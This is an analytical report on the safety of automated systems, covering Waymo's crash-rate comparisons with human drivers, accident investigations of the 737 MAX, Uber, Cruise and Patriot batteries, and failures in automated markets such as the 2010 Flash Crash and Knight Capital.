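The first two intervals follow from Waymo's crash counts, assuming the human rate is exact. All six intervals lie far from zero, so chance is a very poor explanation for the difference in injuries.

Results for single cities are less certain. Teoh and colleagues found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and 3 per cent more in Austin, where Waymo had just two crashes. Differences in police practice may explain much of the smaller reduction in San Francisco. Injury crashes make up about half of the human drivers' crashes recorded there, compared with less than a third in Phoenix, which suggests that San Francisco's police record fewer minor crashes. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76 per cent lower.

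In these records, other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than they hit human-driven ones, although carmakers had feared that cautious automatic braking would cause more such collisions. The interval, from 65 per cent fewer to 3 per cent more, just includes no difference. Waymo's advantage is smallest in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169.

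### Whether the mileage is enough for a claim about deaths

Waymo's figures combine deaths and serious injuries. The company says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone, and a rough calculation supports this. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than Kalra and Paddock's partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash and excludes freeways, which are safer per mile.

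At that rate, a fleet no safer than human drivers would be expected to have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time. The absence of fatal Waymo crashes from the IIHS study is therefore weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Over 271 million miles, a fleet no safer than human drivers would be expected to have six fatal crashes. It would have two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time and one or none about 2 per cent of the time, so only one or none would be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Over 500 million miles, with 11 expected, five or fewer would be enough.

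Other evidence suggests that Waymo's cars do prevent deaths. Serious injuries and deaths often result from the same kinds of crash, and the cars have no driver who could be drunk. Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, and the results depend on how well it modelled the other driver. The cars probably reduce deaths, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

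### Criticisms of the comparison

Waymo's employees wrote most of the studies. The company publishes its mileage and the official number of every crash it counts, so others can repeat the calculations. The IIHS reached a similar result with a different method, but it relied on Waymo's mileage and accounts of its crashes. The law requires Waymo to report crashes, but the company publishes its mileage voluntarily. Overstating the mileage would lower every crash rate, but Waymo would need to have overstated it more than fivefold to explain the whole difference in injuries.

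Some analysts complain that Waymo's cars drive only on city streets that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues could not correct for this because they had no mileage data by speed limit. Waymo's weighting by district addresses part of the problem. Adjusting for the hours of driving would favour Waymo, because its cars work late at night, when human drivers crash most. Scanlon and colleagues estimate that people driving at the same times and places as Waymo would crash 1.4 to 1.7 times as often as the average driver.

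No adjustment can account for conditions in which the cars have not driven. None of the five areas has much snow. The published comparison also excludes freeways, because Waymo has driven too little on them, so it does not cover the construction zones that led to the 2026 recall.

Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to account for crashes that police did not record. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so any unreported human crashes in those categories make its cars look worse relative to human drivers than they are.

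A stronger objection is that many driverless cars are empty, so there is nobody inside to be hurt. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. In the IIHS study, 81 per cent of the crashes of empty Waymo cars caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent when someone was inside. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82 per cent. This answers the suggestion that the cars crash as often as human drivers but hurt fewer people. Empty trips may still add traffic, which would cancel some of the benefit to the public.

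Streetsblog (2026), a site that campaigns for safer streets, argued that the average human driver may also be too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, texting or speeding. Teoh and colleagues agree that doing better than average does not make a car "safe", but nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. Insurance records allow a partial test. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for all human-driven cars and 90 per cent fewer than for recent models with modern safety equipment. Waymo's advantage therefore remains large against newer cars, though some of their drivers may also have been drunk, texting or speeding.

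Simple mistakes with crash figures can mislead in either direction. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled because its fleet had grown, while its crash rate per mile fell. Another mistake is to compare a company's crashed vehicles per mile with the national number of crashes per mile. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so in 2022 the United States had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. This comparison would make a fleet as safe as human drivers look about 75 per cent worse.

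### Tesla and the Chinese fleets

No comparison of this kind exists for Waymo's competitors. As Teoh and colleagues note, other operators of driverless cars in the United States publish little or no mileage, and no national rule requires them to. Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, appears in the federal data with 41 driverless crashes that may have been reported to the police. Its crash rate cannot be calculated without mileage data.

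Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025, at first with an employee in the car who could stop it. The company's published safety figures mostly concern its customers' cars, whose drivers must supervise the system. The figures cover billions of miles, but they measure the driver and the software together. If a driver prevents a crash by grabbing the wheel, the software's mistake is not counted in the crash rate, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how often the cars would crash without a driver.

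In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in several large cities. They announce total rides and distance driven, mainly to investors. Outsiders also need a public record of individual crashes, with common definitions, and the human crash rate on the same streets to compare these taxis with human drivers.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to NHTSA, which doesn't require mileage data. This method can show that a fleet has relatively few crashes at intersections, but not how often the fleet crashes, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. Waymo's results are therefore evidence only about Waymo's cars, and judging another company's cars requires separate evidence.

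### Failures that many cars share

The intervals in the table assume that crashes happen independently. This is reasonable for ordinary collisions, but a single cause can affect hundreds of cars at once.

In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, blocking other vehicles, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars sent so many requests at once that the replies were delayed.

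Suppose the staff in a control room can answer 30 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises the number to 100, the backlog grows by 70 a minute. After ten minutes, 700 requests are waiting, and a new one will take more than 20 minutes to reach the front. Keeping a person in the loop works well when cars meet difficulties one at a time, but it creates a common-cause failure when they all need help at once. Stopping, the car's usual safe state, also becomes more dangerous when many cars do it in the same streets.

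Crash statistics include little of the disruption that stopped driverless cars cause. Waymo's figures count any collision with one of its stopped cars, but if a car delays an ambulance without a collision, the figures omit the delay and count the car's miles as crash-free.

Waymo's cars also shared a different kind of fault, in how they responded to stopped school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus halts with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Austin's school district repeatedly recorded Waymo cars driving past stopped buses, and the violations continued after a first software update. Waymo recalled the software that December. The pattern was alarming even without an injury, because the whole fleet ran the same software and any car could make the same mistake.

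Earlier recalls had also covered whole groups of cars. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites Reuters reports from May 2025 that Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars after minor collisions, and that Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, issued a software recall after a crash in Las Vegas.

Mileage is a poor guide to the risk of rare events that strike a whole fleet, such as a faulty update or a cyberattack that reaches every car. For these events, the natural trial is a year of operation rather than a mile. Waymo has run a public driverless service since 2020. By the rule of three, six years without a fleet-wide disaster would support only the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that such disasters happen less than once every two years on average. Doubling the number of cars would double the miles driven but not the years of operation, and it would make any fleet-wide disaster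 worse.

### How governments approve driverless cars

Regulators have to approve the first driverless cars without statistics about deaths, which are available only after many cars are on the road. In the United States, the federal government does not approve car models before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. The states decide who may operate a driverless fleet. In California, a company needs one permit from the motor vehicle department to test cars without a driver and another to deploy them. A taxi company also needs permission from the state's utilities commission.

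Waymo decides for itself when a new version of its software is ready. It bases the decision on a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, drawing on simulations, track tests and the design of the car. This is a sensible response to the limits of test driving, but as Strigini described, confidence before deployment rests on judgements that the early miles can barely test.

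Britain and the European Union require more before driverless cars go on the road. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires them to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter standard than the average driver used in the American comparisons. EU rules require authorities to examine the manufacturer's safety management, test the vehicle and approve the automated driving system before it goes on sale.

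In the United States, monitoring after approval depends on crash reports NHTSA has required since 2021. In June 2025 the agency raised the reporting threshold for property damage, which removes many minor scrapes but makes older and newer figures harder to compare. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents before they could begin their analysis, and some crash descriptions were completely redacted. They want NHTSA to keep one clear record for each crash, distinguish remote driving from remote advice, and require every company to report its mileage by month and place.

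## Accident investigations of aircraft, cars and air defences

Crash rates only measure how often a fleet fails. Investigators find out how accidents happen by reconstructing them individually from recorded data, wreckage and interviews. Four such investigations, of an airliner, two self-driving cars and a missile battery, describe the machine's part in unusual detail. The controlling computer did not break down in any of the four cases.

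### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose further up when it is already flying nose-high. Boeing countered this with software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, to bring the nose down if the angle of attack passed a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and sensors on both sides of the nose measure it. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) notes that MCAS relied on a single sensor.

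On 29 October 2018 the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, describes what followed in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots raised it again with switches on their control wheels. The switches stopped MCAS for only five seconds, and because the false reading persisted, it then pushed the nose down again. This happened more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few inputs, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

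A different crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft on its previous flight. Their captain noticed the automatic movements and disconnected the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, he told an engineer about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, but the aircraft flew again with the faulty sensor. Indonesia's final report contained 89 findings. According to Bellamy (2019), it attributed the crash to a combination of the misaligned sensor, poor reporting and pilot training, design flaws and weak oversight of certification.

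Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate wrongly. It rated the hazard "major", the second-lowest of four levels, because it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and act immediately. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, permitted this assumption. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that the guidance gave pilots about four seconds to respond, and that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

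The simulator tests behind the rating also made the pilots' task too easy. Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor fault that could trigger it. In the real flights, the false reading also shook the captain's control column, which warns of a stall, and set off airspeed and altitude alerts, so the crews had to work out which of several emergencies they were in. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses.

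After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right one. After MCAS had activated twice, the crew used the switches. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder logged brief electric adjustments, which suggests the crew had turned the stabiliser motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

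Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, and the grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Air101 (2019) described a fix in which MCAS compares both sensors, does not operate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and normally activates only once. In both accidents, the sensors differed by enough that this check would have disabled MCAS. Comparing two sensors does not reveal which one is wrong, but this hardly matters for MCAS because the crew can fly the aircraft without it.

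### Uber's test car in Tempe

MCAS acted on a false measurement, but the sensors on Uber's test car were working properly when the car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) traces the software's output almost second by second.

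Uber's car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at 44 miles an hour when its radar detected a woman crossing the road about 107 metres ahead, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle and then as an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and later classified her as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore could not calculate that she was crossing, and predicted that she would stay still or travel along the lane next to the car's. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crossing.

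The software did not place the woman fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The car made no sound to alert the operator when the pause began. When the pause ended, the software still did not brake hard, because the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make a collision less severe. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car struck the woman at 39 miles an hour.

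When the pause began, the car had about 22 metres left and needed about 27 to stop at the software's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared. It could not have stopped in time, but it would have hit her at about 18 miles an hour if the brakes had reached that limit at that moment. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the actual reduction in impact speed would have been smaller.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off in autonomous mode because its radar could interfere with the radar in Uber's system and the two systems' braking commands might conflict. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and came from the manufacturer, but it suggests that Uber had removed a valuable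 safeguard.

That left the operator to prevent the crash. Video shows that while the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. At the same spot and hour, a police officer driving slowly could see a colleague in dark clothes from 194 metres away.

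The operator had covered the route 73 times in autonomous mode, the kind of long, uneventful watching that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. It seldom checked the cabin videos, although it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

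Uber resumed testing with two people in each car and Volvo's automatic braking switched on. It removed the software's pause before braking and made the software keep an object's history when it reclassified the object. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the pause, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour, so the original worry about false alarms may still have been justified at 45 miles an hour.

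### Cruise's unsafe fallback

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it set off again and dragged her about six metres. Cruise (2024) released an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent that explains why the robotaxi moved again.

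After a collision, the software either made an emergency stop or pulled over to the outermost lane, depending partly on which side of the car had been hit. It inferred the side from the objects it had tracked just before impact. The woman was lying so close to the front bumper that the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. The tracking data put her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. One camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software never classified them. The car stopped only after her body made a wheel slip, which triggered a separate fault response. It might otherwise have gone on for up to 30 metres.

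The industry calls the result of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objects that the term means only a stable stop, not the lowest risk. Pulling over is sensible after many faults, and San Francisco had criticised Cruise for blocking its streets, but it is dangerous when a person may be under the car. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what was happening, but the car was already moving. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after any collision. This would block some lanes, which seems minor compared with the injury such a wait could prevent.

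The first impact is harder to judge. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. But its own calculation shows the car could have stopped in time if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when the woman landed in its lane. The car gave the command to brake half a second after that. Koopman adds that the car had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour while she was walking across its lane, because the software predicted she would be clear in time. He complains that Exponent compares the car with a human only where a human would do badly, and otherwise with an immature robot. There is no dispute about the dragging, since Exponent agrees that an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

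More than 100 Cruise employees knew of the dragging by the next morning. In their first meetings with regulators, Cruise's staff did not mention it aloud, but played or tried to play a video that showed it over connections that kept failing. California suspended the company's permits. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) reports that Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and said a car running the new version would have stayed still. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had gone out of business.

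Unlike the NTSB, Quinn Emanuel was working for the companies involved, Cruise and its owner General Motors. It did not interview the regulators, and Smith (2024) notes that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise also blacked out much of Exponent's analysis before publication. Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents present the company as favourably as possible. The explanation of the dragging is still credible because it counts against Cruise, but the conclusion that a human driver would also have hit the woman deserves more caution.

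### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British military inquiry, published in 2004, found that the rule for recognising such missiles was too broad because its designers had based it on the many types that exist worldwide, not on those Iraq might have. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, most likely because its equipment had lost power. The battery crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they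 lacked a wider picture of nearby aircraft. With about a minute to decide, they fired at the Tornado.

A human was in the loop but had little to go on except the computer's classification. The army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not how to recognise a false alarm. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course. But waiting could have killed the crew if the aircraft had really been a missile.

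The second shootdown happened on 2 April, after commanders had tried to prevent another. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts that crews were by then keeping their launchers on standby so that the computer could not fire without them. When a false ballistic missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The computer was still in automatic mode, so it fired, and the missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18.

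In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that the identification equipment had worked poorly, that operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control, with new displays, software and training to make that possible. It also found that the Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

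The board pointed to a problem that better training cannot remove. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, against those nine missiles. A system that recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile would still raise about four false alarms alongside nine true ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be false. An operator who has learned that the system almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile may conclude that its warnings are almost never wrong, but that does not follow when real attacks are so rare.

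### Comparing the accidents

| | What the computer got wrong | Time for people to act | Safer action available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | It used an angle reading 20 or 59 degrees above the other sensor's | Minutes, but amid several alarms and repeated nose-down inputs | Leave MCAS off |
| Uber | It lost the pedestrian's direction of travel with each new classification | 5.6 seconds from first detection, 0.2 seconds from the alert | Brake |
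| Cruise | It recorded a frontal impact as a side impact | A twentieth of a second before the car moved again | Stay still |
| Patriot and Tornado | It classified an aircraft as a missile | About a minute | Hold fire, at some risk to the crew |

In each case, the designers guarded against one danger in a way that made another kind of accident more likely. Boeing wanted to keep the aircraft's nose from rising too far, Uber to prevent needless braking, Cruise to keep its cars from blocking traffic, and the Patriot's designers to avoid missing a missile. The measures were reasonable responses to those dangers, but the designers seem to have examined one side of the trade-off between false alarms and misses much more closely than the other.

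Boeing and Uber relied too much on people, assuming that a pilot or test operator would catch the software's mistakes, while the army relied too much on the machine. Telling supervisors to be more sceptical would not have helped the Lion Air crew, who opposed MCAS for most of the flight but could not identify it. Comparing two sensors, braking without the pause, or keeping the car still would each have helped in its own case, whatever the person did.

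### What investigations leave out

An investigation starts from an accident, so it can establish how a failure caused harm but not how often it does. The NTSB could show how discarding an object's history led to a death in Tempe, but not how many other pedestrians the software had misclassified without harm or how many rear-end crashes the one-second pause had prevented. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time.

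Estimating an accident rate requires further assumptions. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA calculated that without a fix the 737 MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life of several decades. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the next crash came within months. One early crash does not prove the estimate wrong, but the decision left hundreds of aircraft flying with a fault that investigators already broadly understood.

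Investigators cannot examine the accidents that automation prevents, and in aviation there have probably been many. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the risk of death on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a roughly 39-fold improvement even with the MAX crashes included. Autopilots and flight computers spread over the same period, but so did better engines, weather forecasts and training, so nobody can credit automation with all of the improvement.

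Devices that target one kind of accident give clearer evidence. Crashes in which a working airliner flies into the ground became much rarer after regulators required equipment that warns pilots of approaching terrain. Another device instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend when their aircraft are on a collision course. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after an air traffic controller told one crew to descend while their device was instructing them to climb. That crew obeyed the controller, and the other crew descended as their own device instructed. If both crews had followed their devices, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other. Teaching people to distrust automation would therefore create risks of its own.

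Some safety devices only advise the pilot, but since 2014 many American F-16 fighters have had software that can act alone. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, perhaps after losing consciousness in a hard turn, the software rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it up and hands back control. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. False alarms are rare because the software waits until almost the last moment, when a conscious pilot would normally have acted already. The pilot can override it, and a needless climb usually does no damage.

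## Records and inquiries from automated economic systems

After a failure in an electronic market, investigators can start from a timed list of every trade, usually with the account behind each one, whereas plane crash investigators have to work from wreckage and one or two recorders. Few other automated systems leave such exact records of their failures. But even a complete record shows only what traders did, not how prices would have moved if one of them had stayed out.

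### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint account that September, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* brings their findings together. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examines every trade in the E-mini market, where the fall began. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades entirely by computer.

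Investors were already nervous about European debt when, at 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used an algorithm with a target of selling 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company was using volume as a guide to how much selling the market could absorb, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts among themselves. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm's target for the next would be 900. If short-term traders then resold contracts to one another until volume reached 30,000, the target would rise to 2,700, although no new long-term buyer had appeared. The algorithm sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of the same size, the company had combined manual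 trading with programs that took account of price and time, and had needed more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold much for long, bought many of the first contracts and began selling them at about 2:41. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By 2:45:28 the price had fallen more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, and buyers' waiting orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number that morning.

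At that moment the exchange's computers halted trading for five seconds. They do this when waiting orders are about to push the price outside a set range, which was six index points for the E-mini. Traders can enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the restart price. The E-mini steadied when it reopened at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with giving buyers time to return. It had an interest in that conclusion, but the timing fits. The mutual fund's algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the rest by about 2:51, while prices were climbing.

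Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms' trading systems had shut off automatically because prices had moved so far, and some firms stayed out while their staff checked whether the data were right. Sell orders then reached stub quotes. Dealers posted these offers to buy at absurd prices, as low as a cent, only to meet a duty to quote. According to CME Group, Procter & Gamble hit its low at 2:47:15 and Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54. The New York Stock Exchange had already slowed trading in both, but orders went to other exchanges that might have had fewer buyers.

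Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. By 3:08 most prices had returned to near their earlier levels. The exchanges cancelled the trades beyond the 60 per cent threshold, but anyone who had sold at half price had to accept the loss.

### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' staffs treated the mutual fund's selling as the trigger in a market that was already short of buyers. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". CME Group objected to the emphasis on the fund, whose sale it considered legitimate hedging. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's algorithm had never submitted orders that would trade at once against waiting buyers. But Kirilenko and colleagues note that Menkveld and Yueshen later studied the fund's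 orders and found that about half of them did trade at once against waiting buyers.

Other researchers have looked for the cause in the hours before the sale. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) summarises several of these accounts, including one by Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara. In their account, orders had become so one-sided that dealers risked trading mainly with people who knew more than they did, which gave the dealers a reason to withdraw. In 2015 American prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, of contributing to the crash. His program had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, to make other traders expect prices to fall. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but he had switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the crash.

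High-frequency traders received much of the public blame. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between these traders' buying and price changes was the same during the crash as on the three previous days. Their programs were therefore trading as usual, which included buying in the same seconds that prices rose and selling as they fell. Together with slower market makers, they never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

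Most of these explanations are compatible, because some concern what triggered the fall and others why the market was fragile. The mutual fund's algorithm probably mattered most, since it sold fast and ignored the price. But it kept selling during the recovery, so its sales alone cannot explain why prices fell so far.

Smaller versions of the crash are common. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* mentions 18,520 sudden jumps or drops in single American shares that other researchers had found in data from 2006 to early 2011, or about 14 every trading day. Nearly all corrected themselves before anyone could have reacted. This is reassuring about ordinary errors in trading programs, but less informative about a large sale that reaches many markets at once.

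### Knight Capital's eighth server

The Flash Crash involved thousands of traders, and no single program malfunctioned. By contrast, one faulty software installation caused a trading failure at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the agency's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

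Knight's order router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the code that counted how many shares a parent order had already bought or sold, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. In July 2012 Knight prepared new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new software reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new software to them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

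When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which no longer stopped sending child orders once Knight had filled the parent order. The router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 parent orders in about 45 minutes. This left Knight with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million closing them.

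Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails with the error message "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read such e-mails. When trading began, senior employees saw the positions growing, but the monitoring screen did not show the applicable limits, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers then tried to fix the problem without disconnecting the router. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, and this activated Power Peg on those servers too.

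These people were only nominally on the loop. They could have cut the connection at any moment, but they had no instructions on when to do so and no clear picture of the fault. A simple automatic limit would have been more useful. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have stopped the router almost immediately. Even with a $100 million limit, the router would have stopped after about 40 seconds, with a loss of about $7 million at the same rate.

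The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the error had pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million within days, and it merged with a rival the next year. Other investors were affected less. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half the trades while the price moved by over 10 per cent, so some investors traded at poor prices and others at unusually good ones. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks.

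### Forced sales in the crypto markets

Knight's router repeated an order because its counter was missing. In markets that run on borrowed money, programs can also sell repeatedly because each sale lowers the price, which triggers the next sale.

Much of the trading in cryptocurrencies uses perpetual futures, contracts that track a coin's price and never expire. A trader puts up some money, the collateral, and takes a position many times larger. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who uses $1,000 to take a $10,000 position. If the price drops by 10 per cent, the collateral is gone, so the exchange automatically sells the position earlier, perhaps after a 9 per cent fall, when $100 remains. But if the price is already down 12 per cent by the time the sale goes through, the loss is $1,200 and somebody else must cover the missing $200.

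A forced sale can also push the price down far enough to trigger others. Suppose that selling $100 million of a coin lowers its price by 1 per cent, and each 1 per cent fall forces another $50 million of sales. The sales then shrink by half in each round:

$100m + $50m + $25m + … = $200m.

More generally, if each dollar of forced selling causes another *λ* dollars of it, total selling is 1 ÷ (1 − *λ*) times the initial sale. That is twice the initial sale at *λ* = 0.5 and ten times at *λ* = 0.9. If *λ* is 1 or more, the selling continues until borrowers run out of positions or buyers return.

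On 10 October 2025, an American threat of new tariffs on China set off the largest wave of forced sales that crypto markets had seen. Prices fell for about half an hour and then partly recovered. *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries*, a 2026 paper from the Bank for International Settlements, puts the direct losses at $19 billion or more. This appears to be the total size of the positions that exchanges closed. Traders would then have lost much less, since closing a $10,000 position may wipe out only $1,000 of collateral. But exchanges reported only one or two forced sales a second, so the true total was probably higher.

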